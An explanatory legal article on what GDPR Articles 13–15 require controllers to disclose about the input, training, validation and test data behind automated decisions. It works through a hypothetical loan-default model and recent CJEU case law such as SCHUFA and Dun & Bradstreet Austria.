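# What people must be told about the data behind an AI decision: input, training, validation and test data under GDPR Articles 13 and 14

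## Which data lie behind an AI decision, and what do Articles 13 and 14 require?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person (the "data subject"). Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under the duty to inform in Articles 13 and 14, the controller must tell people, without waiting for a request, who is using their data, for what purpose and on what legal ground. If it uses the data to make certain decisions by computer alone, it must also give them meaningful information about the "logic involved".

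Articles 13 and 14 mention neither machine learning nor training data. This causes trouble when an organisation uses a model built from examples, because the duty to inform then has to fit two stages of using personal data. Developers first build and check the model on records about many people, and later the organisation enters one person's details to get a result.

The 2016 wording of the two articles still applies in December 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and the member states agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, and the expected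 date is February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

### One applicant and 100,000 past loans

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default (stop repaying). Developers built the model from the records of 100,000 past loans. Each record shows how the loan ended and what the lender knew about the borrower at the start, such as income, type of work and existing debts. A self-employed person applies for a loan online. The model estimates a risk of default above the lender's limit, and the lender's software sends a refusal.

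The input data are the details about this applicant that the model uses to reach its result. Some come from the application form, some come from a credit agency, and the lender calculates others, such as the ratio of debts to income.

The other three kinds of data come from the past loans, which the developers divided into 70,000 for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. This division is called the data split.

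Training data are the examples from which the model gets its parameters, the numbers that fix how much each detail counts. A training procedure repeatedly makes predictions for the 70,000 loans, compares them with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. If self-employed borrowers in those records defaulted more often than employees on the same income, the model will tend to apply that pattern to the new applicant, whose own data did not contribute to it.

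Developers usually train several versions of a model, varying the details it uses, its complexity and the length of training. The 70,000 training loans are a poor basis for choosing between them, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in those loans as closely as the real pattern, a fault called overfitting. A model that simply stored all 70,000 outcomes would make no mistakes on them but would be useless for anyone new. So the developers compare the versions on the validation data, 15,000 loans that none of them has trained on.

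The developers hold back another 15,000 loans because the version with the best validation score tends to look better than it is. If twenty versions each misjudge about 10% of borrowers in the long run, their error rates on 15,000 validation loans will scatter around 10% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 15,000), or about a quarter of a percentage point. The developers pick the version with the lowest rate. If the twenty results scatter independently, that rate will on average be near 9.5%, about half a point below the version's long-run error rate. This distortion grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of validation loans. Test data are the examples that the developers leave alone until the choice is final, and they give an estimate free of this effect, but only once. If the developers look at the test result, adjust the model and test again, they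 are using the test data as validation data.

Usage varies, and some fields call the final check "validation". A lender's statement that it "validated" its model could therefore refer to either set.

### Two notices and a right to ask

Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that the controller collects from the data subject, and Article 14 covers data that it obtains in some other way (European Union, 2016). In a loan application, Article 13 applies to the form the applicant fills in, and Article 14 applies to the credit agency's report. The credit score also falls under Article 14, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, applies that article to any personal data that a controller generates itself. The CJEU confirmed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman whom a mobile operator refused a contract of €10 a month after an automated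 credit check.

Articles 13 and 14 require mostly the same information. The controller must give its identity and contact details, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the recipients of the data, any transfer outside the EU, and the storage period or the criteria for setting it. It must also tell people their rights, including the right to complain to a supervisory authority (the national data protection regulator). Article 14 adds the categories of data and their source, which a person who provided the data directly would already know. Only Article 13 requires the controller to say whether the person must provide the data and what happens if they do not.

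The time limits differ more. For the lender they work out like this:

| What happens | Provision | When the lender must inform |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant fills in the lender's form | Article 13(1) and (2) | When it obtains the data |
| The lender gets a report from a credit agency | Article 14(3)(a) | Within a reasonable period, at most one month |
| It uses data from elsewhere to contact the person | Article 14(3)(b) | By the first message at the latest, if that comes sooner |
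| It plans to pass such data to another recipient | Article 14(3)(c) | By the first disclosure at the latest, if that comes sooner |
| It wants to use data it already holds for a new purpose | Articles 13(3) and 14(4) | Before the new use begins |
| A person makes an access request | Articles 12(3) and 15 | Within one month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |

The rule on new purposes matters most for training. A borrower gave a lender an income figure in 2019 to get a loan. If the lender now wants to build a model with that figure, and this is a new purpose, it must tell the borrower before it starts. The exemptions are wider under Article 14 than under Article 13.

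Under Article 12, the controller must give this information in a short, understandable and easily accessible form, using "clear and plain language". It must do so in writing or by other suitable means, and free of charge. It may charge a reasonable fee or refuse a request only if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it does not act on a request, it must give its reasons within a month and mention that the person can complain or go to court. The CJEU also applies the plain-language rule to information about automated decisions, so the lender could not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula.

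Under the right of access in Article 15, anyone may ask a controller whether it holds data about them. If it does, they may access the data, get a copy, and receive much the same information as in the notices under Articles 13 and 14. Article 15(1)(h) repeats those Articles' wording on the logic involved. The CJEU treats the right of access and the duties to give notice as a whole.

An Article 13 notice and an access request still differ in timing. The lender owes the notice when the applicant submits the form, before the model has produced anything, so the notice can describe how the lender decides but cannot explain this refusal. An access request can follow the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it gave, because they cannot contest a decision effectively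 if they do not understand the grounds for it.

### When a decision counts as automated

The words that matter most for AI decisions stand, identically, in Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g). The controller must disclose "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling", of the kind that Article 22(1) and (4) describe. "At least in those cases" it must add "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also explain "the significance and the envisaged consequences of such processing for the data subject". Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their economic situation or reliability. (The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. In *Rights of the data subject*, the third chapter of the UK text, Article 14(2)(g) now refers to safeguards under a new Article 22C.)

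The scope of the "logic involved" is disputed, including whether it covers the data split. Whether the duty applies depends on Article 22, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which matches the lender's refusal exactly.

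Such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies. Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to them, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive categories of data, such as health data.

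However, many lenders buy a score instead of running their own model. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the CJEU judgment generally known as SCHUFA, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions, which would have meant that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

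The Court rejected it. For Article 22 to apply, there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found the concept of a "decision" broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. The processing was automated because nobody contested that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The Court found the effects significant because, according to the German court, banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it.

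The Court also considered that, under a narrower reading, the applicant would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one. The agency could have declined to explain the logic because it had made no decision. Even if the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the bank could not have explained the logic because banks generally do not have that information.

The judgment leaves some cases uncertain. The Court set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, and the facts before it were extreme, so it is unclear whether a bank that departs from the score in one case out of five meets that test. The Court also did not have to consider a lender whose own clerk approves what the lender's own model proposes. Its broad concept of a decision suggests that the score would be the decision there too, but its argument about the gap in protection does not apply, because such a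 lender has the information itself or can be expected to get it. Still, a clerk who never departs from the score contributes very little, so the lender would be rash to assume that Article 22 does not apply.

### What remains owed when a person decides

Now suppose a loan officer handles the application. The officer sees the model's score, reads the applicant's accounts, looks at the orders for the coming year, and sometimes lends against the score. The decision is probably no longer based solely on automated processing, and the lender then has no clear duty to explain the logic involved.

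Nearly all the other rules still apply. The lender must give the ordinary notice under both articles, including its purposes, legal basis, recipients and storage period, and must name the credit agency as the source of the credit report. The applicant can still request access to their data, because that right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which do not depend on Article 22. A score about the applicant is personal data, so the applicant should be able to obtain it and the details behind it, though perhaps not an explanation of how the model got from those details to the score.

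The words "at least in those cases" complicate this. On a modest reading, they set a minimum that controllers may exceed if they wish. A more demanding reading relies on the opening of Articles 13(2) and 14(2), which require the listed information as "necessary to ensure fair and transparent processing". On that reading, fairness might in some cases also require an explanation of a score that weighs heavily with a human decision-maker. The text allows either reading, and the two CJEU judgments do not settle the point because both concerned decisions within Article 22. The demanding reading seems to fit the stated purpose better, but a lender that followed the modest one would have a respectable argument.

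### The applicant and the past borrowers

The self-employed applicant, whom the decision is about, and the up to 100,000 past borrowers in the training data all have a claim to information here. "People in the training data" here includes borrowers whose loans were used for validation and testing. The applicant and the past borrowers may never have had any connection to each other.

As the CJEU described SCHUFA's business, scoring assumes that a person's behaviour can be predicted from that of a group with comparable characteristics. The decision to refuse the applicant therefore depends on how other people repaid their loans.

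The applicant wants to know which personal details counted, whether they were right, and what might have led to another result. The applicant may also ask how many of the 70,000 training loans went to self-employed people and how often the model errs for them. A past borrower wants to know whether the lender is using an old loan file to build a model, on what legal basis, for how long, and how to object. The rules on automated decisions do little for this borrower, because training a model does not in itself decide anything about the people in the examples. The borrower has to rely on the ordinary notice, the rule on new purposes and the right of access, which apply for as long as the records can still identify the borrower.

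The groups can overlap. Someone who repaid a loan in 2019 and applies again in 2026 may be assessed by a model trained partly on their own earlier file. The lender then owes them information both as an applicant and as a person whose data was used for training. A refused applicant leaves no repayment record, so the developers of the next model will not know whether that person would have repaid.

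## What must people be told about their own data used in the decision?

The information the lender must give the refused applicant about each input depends partly on whether the input came from the application form, the credit agency or the lender's own calculations. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers the rest.

### The line between Article 13 and Article 14

The clearest ruling on whether Article 13 or Article 14 applies is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asunto C-422/24* (2025), the Spanish text of a judgment of 18 December 2025. The transport company SL had its ticket inspectors in Stockholm wear cameras that filmed throughout the working day. Each camera overwrote its footage after two minutes (later one) unless the inspector pressed a button, which SL told inspectors to do whenever they fined a passenger or faced a threat. In 2021 the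 Swedish data protection authority fined SL 16 million kronor, including 4 million (about €355,000) for failing to inform passengers as Article 13 requires. SL argued that Article 14 applied because it had collected the data indirectly. An appeal court cancelled the 4 million kronor part of the fine, and Sweden's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice which article applied.

The CJEU held that Article 13 applies because only the source of the data matters, and here the source was the passenger. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025), adds that collection can be direct even if people don't knowingly provide anything. The Court also reasoned that Article 14 lets a controller inform people later because a controller that has no contact with them may find it difficult or impossible to do so at the moment of collection, whereas an inspector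 is standing in front of the passenger. If Article 14 applied, SL could film people without telling them anything at the time, which the Court saw as creating a risk of covert surveillance.

A lender's website can also collect data by observing people. Suppose it records how long an applicant spends on the income question and how often they change the figure, and the model uses both. The applicant is the source of this data, so the lender must give its notice when the recording starts. It cannot wait a month or use the exceptions in Article 14, as the law firm E+H points out in *Cameras just became a transparency problem*. The compliance consultant František Nonnemann, in *CJEU says observed personal data is collected directly from the data subject*, applies the same test to banks' anti-fraud systems and to AI that monitors employees.

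The ruling creates a gap, because Article 13, unlike Article 14, does not require the controller to state the categories of data. Someone who fills in a form knows what they wrote, but a person whose hesitation over a question goes into a model does not know that it did. Read literally, Article 13 would require a lender to explain why it collects data on an applicant's behaviour, but not what kind of data it collects. Recital 60 supports telling the applicant, because it says controllers should provide any further information that fairness requires in the circumstances. For automated decisions, the Court closed the gap in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by holding that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. A lender would do best to name the categories for all its input data, whichever Article applies.

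The rule that Article 14 covers data a controller generates itself comes from *Másdi* (C-169/23), a Hungarian case about COVID-19 certificates. According to the compliance service DataGuidance, the CJEU held that one of the article's exemptions covers all data not collected directly from the person, including data the controller generates in the course of its work. Article 14 therefore covers the lender's risk estimate.

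It is less clear whether Article 14 covers the ratio of debts to income if the lender calculates it only from the form. When the Court recalled *Másdi* in the body-camera judgment, it referred to data that the controller generates "from such data", meaning data obtained from another person. The ratio does not fit that phrase. But in the same judgment the Court defined Article 14 as covering whatever Article 13 does not, so the ratio cannot fall outside both. Article 14 therefore probably covers it, and the lender would need to add one more line to its notice.

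Telling applicants about generated data is especially important. An applicant can check an income figure against a bank statement, but an inference such as "likely to lose work within a year" may be wrong even when every fact behind it is correct, and the applicant cannot challenge it without knowing that it exists.

### Categories, sources and compulsory answers

Article 14(1)(d) requires only the categories of data, so the lender can write "missed payments in the last twelve months" without giving a number. The GDPR does not specify how narrow a category must be. "Financial data" would arguably satisfy the wording, but the applicant would not learn whether the lender looks at savings, overdrafts or a late phone bill. Since Article 12 requires information that people can understand, the narrower label is safer.

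Under Article 14(2)(f), the lender must also give the source of the data and, where applicable, say that the source is publicly accessible. Recital 61 lets a controller give general information instead when it cannot give the origin because it used several sources. A lender that buys from a single agency cannot rely on this, so "trusted third parties" would not be enough. A lender that merges data from several suppliers should record which supplier each item came from.

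There is some doubt about how far back the duty to name a source goes. A missed payment might pass from a phone company to the agency and then to the lender. The English text requires the lender to say from which source the data "originate", which could mean the phone company. Naming the agency probably satisfies the Article, since the lender may know nothing more. But an applicant who wants to correct the entry has to find the company that reported it, so the lender should also name that company if it can.

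Under Article 13(2)(e), the lender must tell applicants whether a law or contract requires their answers, whether they are obliged to give them, and what may happen if they don't. PPC Land reports in *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* that the CJEU gave a reason for notice at the time of collection in a 2025 case under the parallel rules for EU institutions: it lets people make an informed decision about whether to hand over their data.

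Developers can design a model to treat a missing answer on a form as a value in its own right, so a borrower who leaves "savings" empty may get a worse estimate than one who enters a small sum. Borrowers are unlikely to guess this. If a lender's model works this way, labelling the question "optional" is misleading unless the lender explains how leaving it blank can affect the estimate.

### A refused phone contract and its "equal weighting"

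These duties require a controller to tell people what kinds of data it uses. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10-a-month phone contract, concerned how much the controller must also explain about one person's result. The customer, called CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit assessor (D&B) to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court. It had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

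In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The decision became final, but D&B supplied nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such decisions, to make D&B comply. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, so she took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

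That court noticed that the score D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, even though the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" was already a poor explanation, and it seemed to explain a different result.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose, then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU compared this phrase across language versions. For "meaningful", the Dutch version has "useful" and the Romanian "relevant", while the English can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court decided that these senses complement each other. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". The Court used both terms in holding that CK may require D&B to explain "the procedure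 and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the specific result, in a concise and intelligible form.

The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item, but its reasoning covers much of it:

| What the expert wanted D&B to disclose | What follows from the judgment |
|---|---|
| CK's data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She can get it under the general right of access, and the explanation must also make clear which data D&B used |
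| The mathematical formula | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and D&B does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
| The value that D&B gave CK on each factor | No express answer, though the values would help to show how D&B applied its principles to her |
| The ranges within which different data earn the same value | No express answer; telling her how changed data would have altered the result may do the same work |
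| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, as a check | Where D&B objects that these contain other people's data or trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which decides what CK may see |

The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. If D&B never sent her the real profile, she can obtain it through her right of access. The difference between that profile and the "equal weighting" result is part of the logic involved, so D&B has to explain it. However, the Court did not give her a general right to enough information to verify herself that an explanation is true, as the Vienna court had hoped it would.

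### Why a formula fails and changed inputs may work

Besides a complex formula, the Court rejected a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The reason is easy to see even with a model far simpler than any lender would use:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.4 + 0.3S + 3D + 0.6M

Here p is the estimated risk of default. S is 1 for a self-employed person and 0 for an employee, D is the share of income spent on loan repayments, and M is the number of missed payments in the last year. The lender refuses anyone whose p is above 12%. The applicant is self-employed, has a monthly income of €3,000 and spends €900 of it on loan repayments (D = 0.3), and has missed one payment. That makes z = −1.6 and p about 16.8%.

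An engineer could check this in a minute. Most applicants would not be able to tell from it why they failed, and a real model may have hundreds of inputs and no formula that fits on a page. The Court suggested another way. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the loan applicant, that would look like this:

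| One change to the applicant's data | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | Refused |
| No missed payment | 10.0% | Accepted |
| Repayments at 16% of income instead of 30% | 11.7% | Accepted |
| Employee instead of self-employed | 13.0% | Refused |

The applicant now knows to check first whether the phone company reported the missed payment by mistake. If it did, correcting the entry is enough to get the loan. If the entry is right, the applicant can see roughly how much debt to pay off before trying again.

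Reporting single changes can hide a factor that matters, as the last row shows. Being an employee would not have changed the result, so a lender could truthfully report that self-employment made no difference to the outcome. But an employee with one missed payment who spends 26% of income on loans has an estimate of 11.7% and gets the loan, while a self-employed person with the same figures has an estimate of 15.2% and does not. The lender also chooses which changes to report. The Court said only that a national court "could" accept this kind of explanation in a case like CK's. A careful lender would add which way each factor pushes the estimate, and roughly how far.

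### Before the decision and after it

Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the "logic involved" meant only general information about how a system works, which a controller can give in advance. Metikoš's Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) describes how other scholars relied on the right to contest a decision in their reply. The CJEU has since adopted their argument for access requests.

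The notice on the application form comes too early for that, but it can tell the applicant which data the model uses, where they come from, whether each factor tends to raise or lower the estimate, and what happens if the estimate exceeds the limit. The European data protection authorities' guidelines, which the CJEU cites, recommend "real, tangible examples" of the consequences. The notice about the agency's report may arrive later, even after the refusal, but Article 14 also requires it to give the categories and sources of the data, though not the actual values.

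To get the figures themselves, the applicant has to make an access request. The reply must contain the figures the lender received and those it generated, including the risk estimate, with enough context to make them intelligible. According to the law firm Wiggin's account of the Court's case law on copies of personal data, this context matters especially where a controller has generated data from other data, or where an empty field itself reveals something about the person. Giving "0.168" or a blank next to "savings" without explanation would not be enough.

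The CJEU ruled in March 2026 that a company, such as a lender, can refuse even a first access request as excessive if the person makes it solely to claim compensation afterwards. The case, reported by Agence Europe in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, involved a man who had entered his details in a form on a German optician's website. A loan applicant who wants to know why they were refused has a different purpose.

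### The data behind decisions about drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal already dealt with much of this in April 2023, in three judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Metikoš reports that a group of London drivers, helped by their union, asked how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of the requests and required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons.

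An aggregate weight by itself might show a driver that cancelled trips count for more than ratings, for example, but not how the driver's own cancellations affected their score. The CJEU's later standard is stricter on this point because it concerns the person's own data and a specific result.

One judgment concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud without speaking to them. Uber said that a team in Kraków had investigated each case. The court was not convinced that this was much more than a symbolic step, according to *April 2023*, a summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on labour law. It ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the personal data on which it had based the closures, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful. The rulings also covered data that the companies had generated about drivers.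 The trade outlet TaxiPoint reports that the court gave drivers a right to see profiles held internally and the performance tags attached to them, and that it ordered Ola to give meaningful information about its use of earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a case record kept by the EU's agency for working conditions.

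The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the phrase "at least in those cases" can just as well refer to automated decision-making in general, and notes that in 2020 the Austrian authority granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš concedes that the court's view is understandable because the wording is unclear. Under either reading, a driver or borrower can still ask for their data.

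### What the lender could write

For the simple model above, the lender could put the input data part of its notice next to the start of the form, with a link to the rest (its identity, legal basis, storage periods and so on). The CJEU accepted this kind of layered notice for the body cameras, with the most important information on a sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible.

> A computer decides on your application. It estimates the risk that you will stop repaying, and we refuse the loan if that risk is above 12%. We use the details you give us about your monthly income, type of work and current loan repayments. No law obliges you to give us these details, but we cannot assess your application without them. Your phone number is optional and does not affect the decision. Example Credit Agency tells us how many payments you have missed in the last twelve months. It collects this information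 from banks and phone companies, not from public sources. We then calculate the share of your income that goes on loan repayments. A higher share, each missed payment and being self-employed all raise the estimated risk. For example, an employee who spends 20% of income on repayments and has missed no payments has an estimated risk of about 6%. With two missed payments it would be about 17%, and we would refuse the loan.

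After the refusal, the applicant asks what data the lender used and why it said no. The lender could reply:

> We refused your loan because the computer estimated a 17% risk that you would stop repaying, and our limit is 12%. You told us on your form that you have a monthly income of €3,000, repay €900 a month on loans and are self-employed. Example Credit Agency reported one missed payment, a phone bill due in March 2026. We calculated that repayments take up 30% of your income. The repayments raised your estimated risk most, followed by the missed payment. Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 10% and you would have got the loan. You would also have got it if repayments had taken up 16% of your income or less. If you had been an employee, the estimate would have been 13%, still above our limit, but with somewhat lower repayments your type of work could have decided the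 result. If any of these details is wrong, you can tell us, and we will correct it and assess you again. You can ask Example Credit Agency to correct its own record. You can also give us your view and ask for a member of our staff to review the decision.

Some of this goes further than the law clearly demands. Article 13 does not expressly require a list of the details the applicant is about to type in, and no ruling obliges a lender to publish its 12% limit. The reply is also easier to write because the model has only three inputs. With three hundred, the lender would still have to hand over all the applicant's data on request, but it would have to choose a few changes to report. It should calculate those by rerunning the real model with altered data. A simplified model is easier to describe, but it may give a different answer from the model that refused the loan, and the applicant has a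 right to know the principles the lender actually applied.

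## Does the "logic involved" include the training, validation and test data?

In its reply, the lender explained to the refused applicant how the model treated their details, but not why a missed payment adds 0.6 to the model's sum or self-employment adds 0.3. The training procedure set those numbers by fitting them to 70,000 past loans. Training on different loans would have produced different numbers and perhaps a different decision.

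Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR do not mention training, validation or test data. The applicant can claim information about them only if they belong to the "logic involved". On a narrow reading, the logic involved is the way the finished model used the applicant's own data. On a wide reading, it also includes how the developers produced the model, so far as this affects the result, and therefore includes some facts about the past loans. The CJEU has not expressly chosen between the two readings, and its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused phone contract, contains arguments for both.

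### The case for the narrow reading

The ruling at the end of the judgment favours the narrow reading, because there the CJEU referred only to the procedure and principles for using "the personal data concerning that person". Training on past loans did not use the applicant's data. A lender could argue that the "logic involved" is the finished formula it applied to the applicant, and does not include how its developers found that formula.

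The Court also restated the Vienna court's questions as asking whether a person can demand "an exhaustive explanation", but its answer drops "exhaustive" and requires "relevant information". Since the Court rejected even a step-by-step description of the decision, a description of every step in making the model would hardly be acceptable. The Court suggested explaining a result by showing how different inputs would have changed it, which involves no training data.

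An Article 13 notice comes too early to explain the refusal, but it can describe the past loans, because the developers finished training and testing the model before the applicant opened the form. Timing is therefore a poor argument against describing them. The exception is a model that keeps learning. Custers and Heijne (2022) point out in *The right of access in automated decision-making* that such a model may later give a different result for the same details. The notice could then describe the training data only up to the day the lender wrote it.

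### The case for the wide reading

Earlier passages in the judgment support the wide reading. In paragraph 42 the CJEU found that "logic involved" could cover a wide range of logics in the use of "personal data and other data". In paragraph 43 it concluded that the phrase covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles for using personal data automatically to get a result. Neither paragraph is limited to the applicant's own data.

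However, the Court was only discussing the wording at that point. It then considered the provision's context and purpose, and by paragraph 58 the phrase had become "the personal data of the data subject". The ruling keeps that limit. "Other data" may also mean data used more directly in the decision than training data, such as average income in the applicant's district, if the model uses that as an input.

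The Court's link between Articles 13, 14 and 15 gives the wide reading only limited support, because it does not establish whether facts about the training data are part of the "logic involved". If people can get those facts on request under Article 15, the general ones probably belong in the notices under Articles 13 and 14 too.

A better argument for including training data is the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions. An applicant may suspect, for example, that the model is wrong about self-employed people in general, but has nothing to support that suspicion without some information about the training data.

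Recital 71, on which the Court relied, also supports the broader reading. It asks controllers to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and to minimise the risk of errors. A defender of the narrow reading would reply that checking the statistics is a job for the supervisory authority, which can demand all the information it needs under Article 58. The underlying disagreement is probably about whether individuals may challenge the model itself or only its treatment of their details. Article 22(3) gives them a right to contest "the decision", which can be wrong because the model is wrong.

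The Vienna court came close to asking this directly. Its list of things the person might be entitled to included "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables", and in a model like the lender's, the parameters originate in the training data. The CJEU answered the Vienna court's question together with several others and did not go through the list. This is weak evidence that the Court rejected the item, because it did not individually confirm the list's entry for input data either, and it clearly wants people to know about that data. The item may also not concern training data, since "origin" could simply mean where D&B obtained its variables.

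### The dispute over a right to explanation

The older dispute over whether the GDPR requires explanations of individual decisions also bears on training data. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published the best-known rebuttal, *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, in 2017. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, and argued that a notice given before a decision can logically explain only the system.

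Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues, because a person can make an access request after a refusal. But it uses the same wording as the notice duties, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so they thought that it too covered only the system. They also relied on the drafting history. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation into the binding text. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested the recital instead, and the final text adopted the Council's approach. Wachter and colleagues inferred that legislators had left the right out of Article 22 on purpose. They argued that a recital can help to interpret an unclear article but cannot create a right.

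The CJEU reached the opposite result without rejecting that last point. It based the right on Article 15(1)(h), which is vaguely worded, and used Recital 71 to interpret it. It did not rely on the drafting history.

The distinction between system and decision does not settle whether the "logic involved" includes training data. Wachter and colleagues treat information about "reference or profile groups" as information about the specific decision, so in their view the GDPR would not have required the lender to tell the applicant how other self-employed borrowers had fared. The years the loans cover, or the kinds of customer they include, are more like general facts about the system. Their account therefore leaves room for disclosing some information about training data, even though it was the most restrictive of the main positions.

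Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 with an account of what makes information "meaningful", which Custers and Heijne summarise as four requirements. The information must mean something to the person concerned, presumably someone without technical knowledge. It must be useful for a right that the person wants to exercise, and it must reach a minimum level that makes exercising that right possible. The standard should also stay flexible, because rigid rules may not suit every case. On this approach, a fact about the training data counts as meaningful information if the applicant needs it to contest the refusal, so nobody has to decide in the abstract whether training data are part of the logic.

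Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, also in 2017, argued for a "right to legibility" and distinguished the "architecture" of an automated decision from its "implementation". Custers and Heijne connect this distinction with the difference between the technology and its effects on people. Training data would fit most naturally under architecture, because the model is built from them.

The CJEU's reasoning is closest to Selbst and Powles, because it derives the content of the right from what people need it for. The Advocate General, who advised the court in the case, had done the same. According to Fieldfisher's *What Constitutes "Meaningful Information" About Automated Decision-Making?* (2024), a law firm's summary of his opinion, he treated "meaningful information" as a functional concept and saw no duty to disclose algorithms. This approach favours the wide reading in principle, but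 only for facts that are useful to the person.

Custers and Heijne write that a description of the logic could include accuracy, error rates and requirements for the quality of the data, but that most such details would not be meaningful to the average person. They compare this with medicine, where a patient needs to know what a painkiller is for, how to take it, its limitations and its side effects, but has little use for the chemical formula. The comparison supports the wide reading more than they seem to intend, because an error rate from the test data is the same kind of fact as the frequency of a side effect. Manufacturers learn that frequency by trying the medicine on other people, and patients understand "up to 1 in 10" well enough.

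### What the regulators recommend

The most influential guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251, 2017). The Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, revised the guidelines in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party later that year and endorsed the guidelines.

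WP251 says profiling can have three stages: collecting data, analysing them to find correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. Controllers must meet the GDPR's requirements at every stage. For the lender, the analysis stage is training, which makes it harder to dismiss how the model was made as mere background. But the explanation to the applicant need not cover every stage, since the lender may owe its duties at the training stage to past borrowers instead.

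In the main text of its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party says controllers must tell people the criteria for a decision in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. In its example of a refused loan, the lender lists the main characteristics it considered, such as arrears and insolvency records, with their source and relevance. The lender also says its scoring methods are "regularly tested to ensure they remain fair, effective and unbiased". This is the example's only mention of testing, and a lender could include it without giving any test results.

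WP251's annex of good practice recommendations goes further, under which controllers should consider telling people how they build any profile they use, "including any statistics used in the analysis", and why the profile is relevant to the decision. On a natural reading, this includes at least a general account of the past loans. However, when the CJEU relied on WP251, it cited the main text on simple explanations and tangible examples, not these recommendations. WP251 also recommends regular checks of data sets for bias, but as an internal safeguard.

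The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide in February 2020 that is more specific. As summarised in Clifford Chance's *Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a law firm's briefing, it treats training and validation as stages that may involve personal data. A technical reference to the algorithm is not enough to inform people. They should be able to understand how the processing behaves, for example from details of:

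- the data used, their age and their relative importance
- the quality of the data and the type of patterns used
- any profiling and what it implies
- whether there is qualified human supervision
- audits of the system

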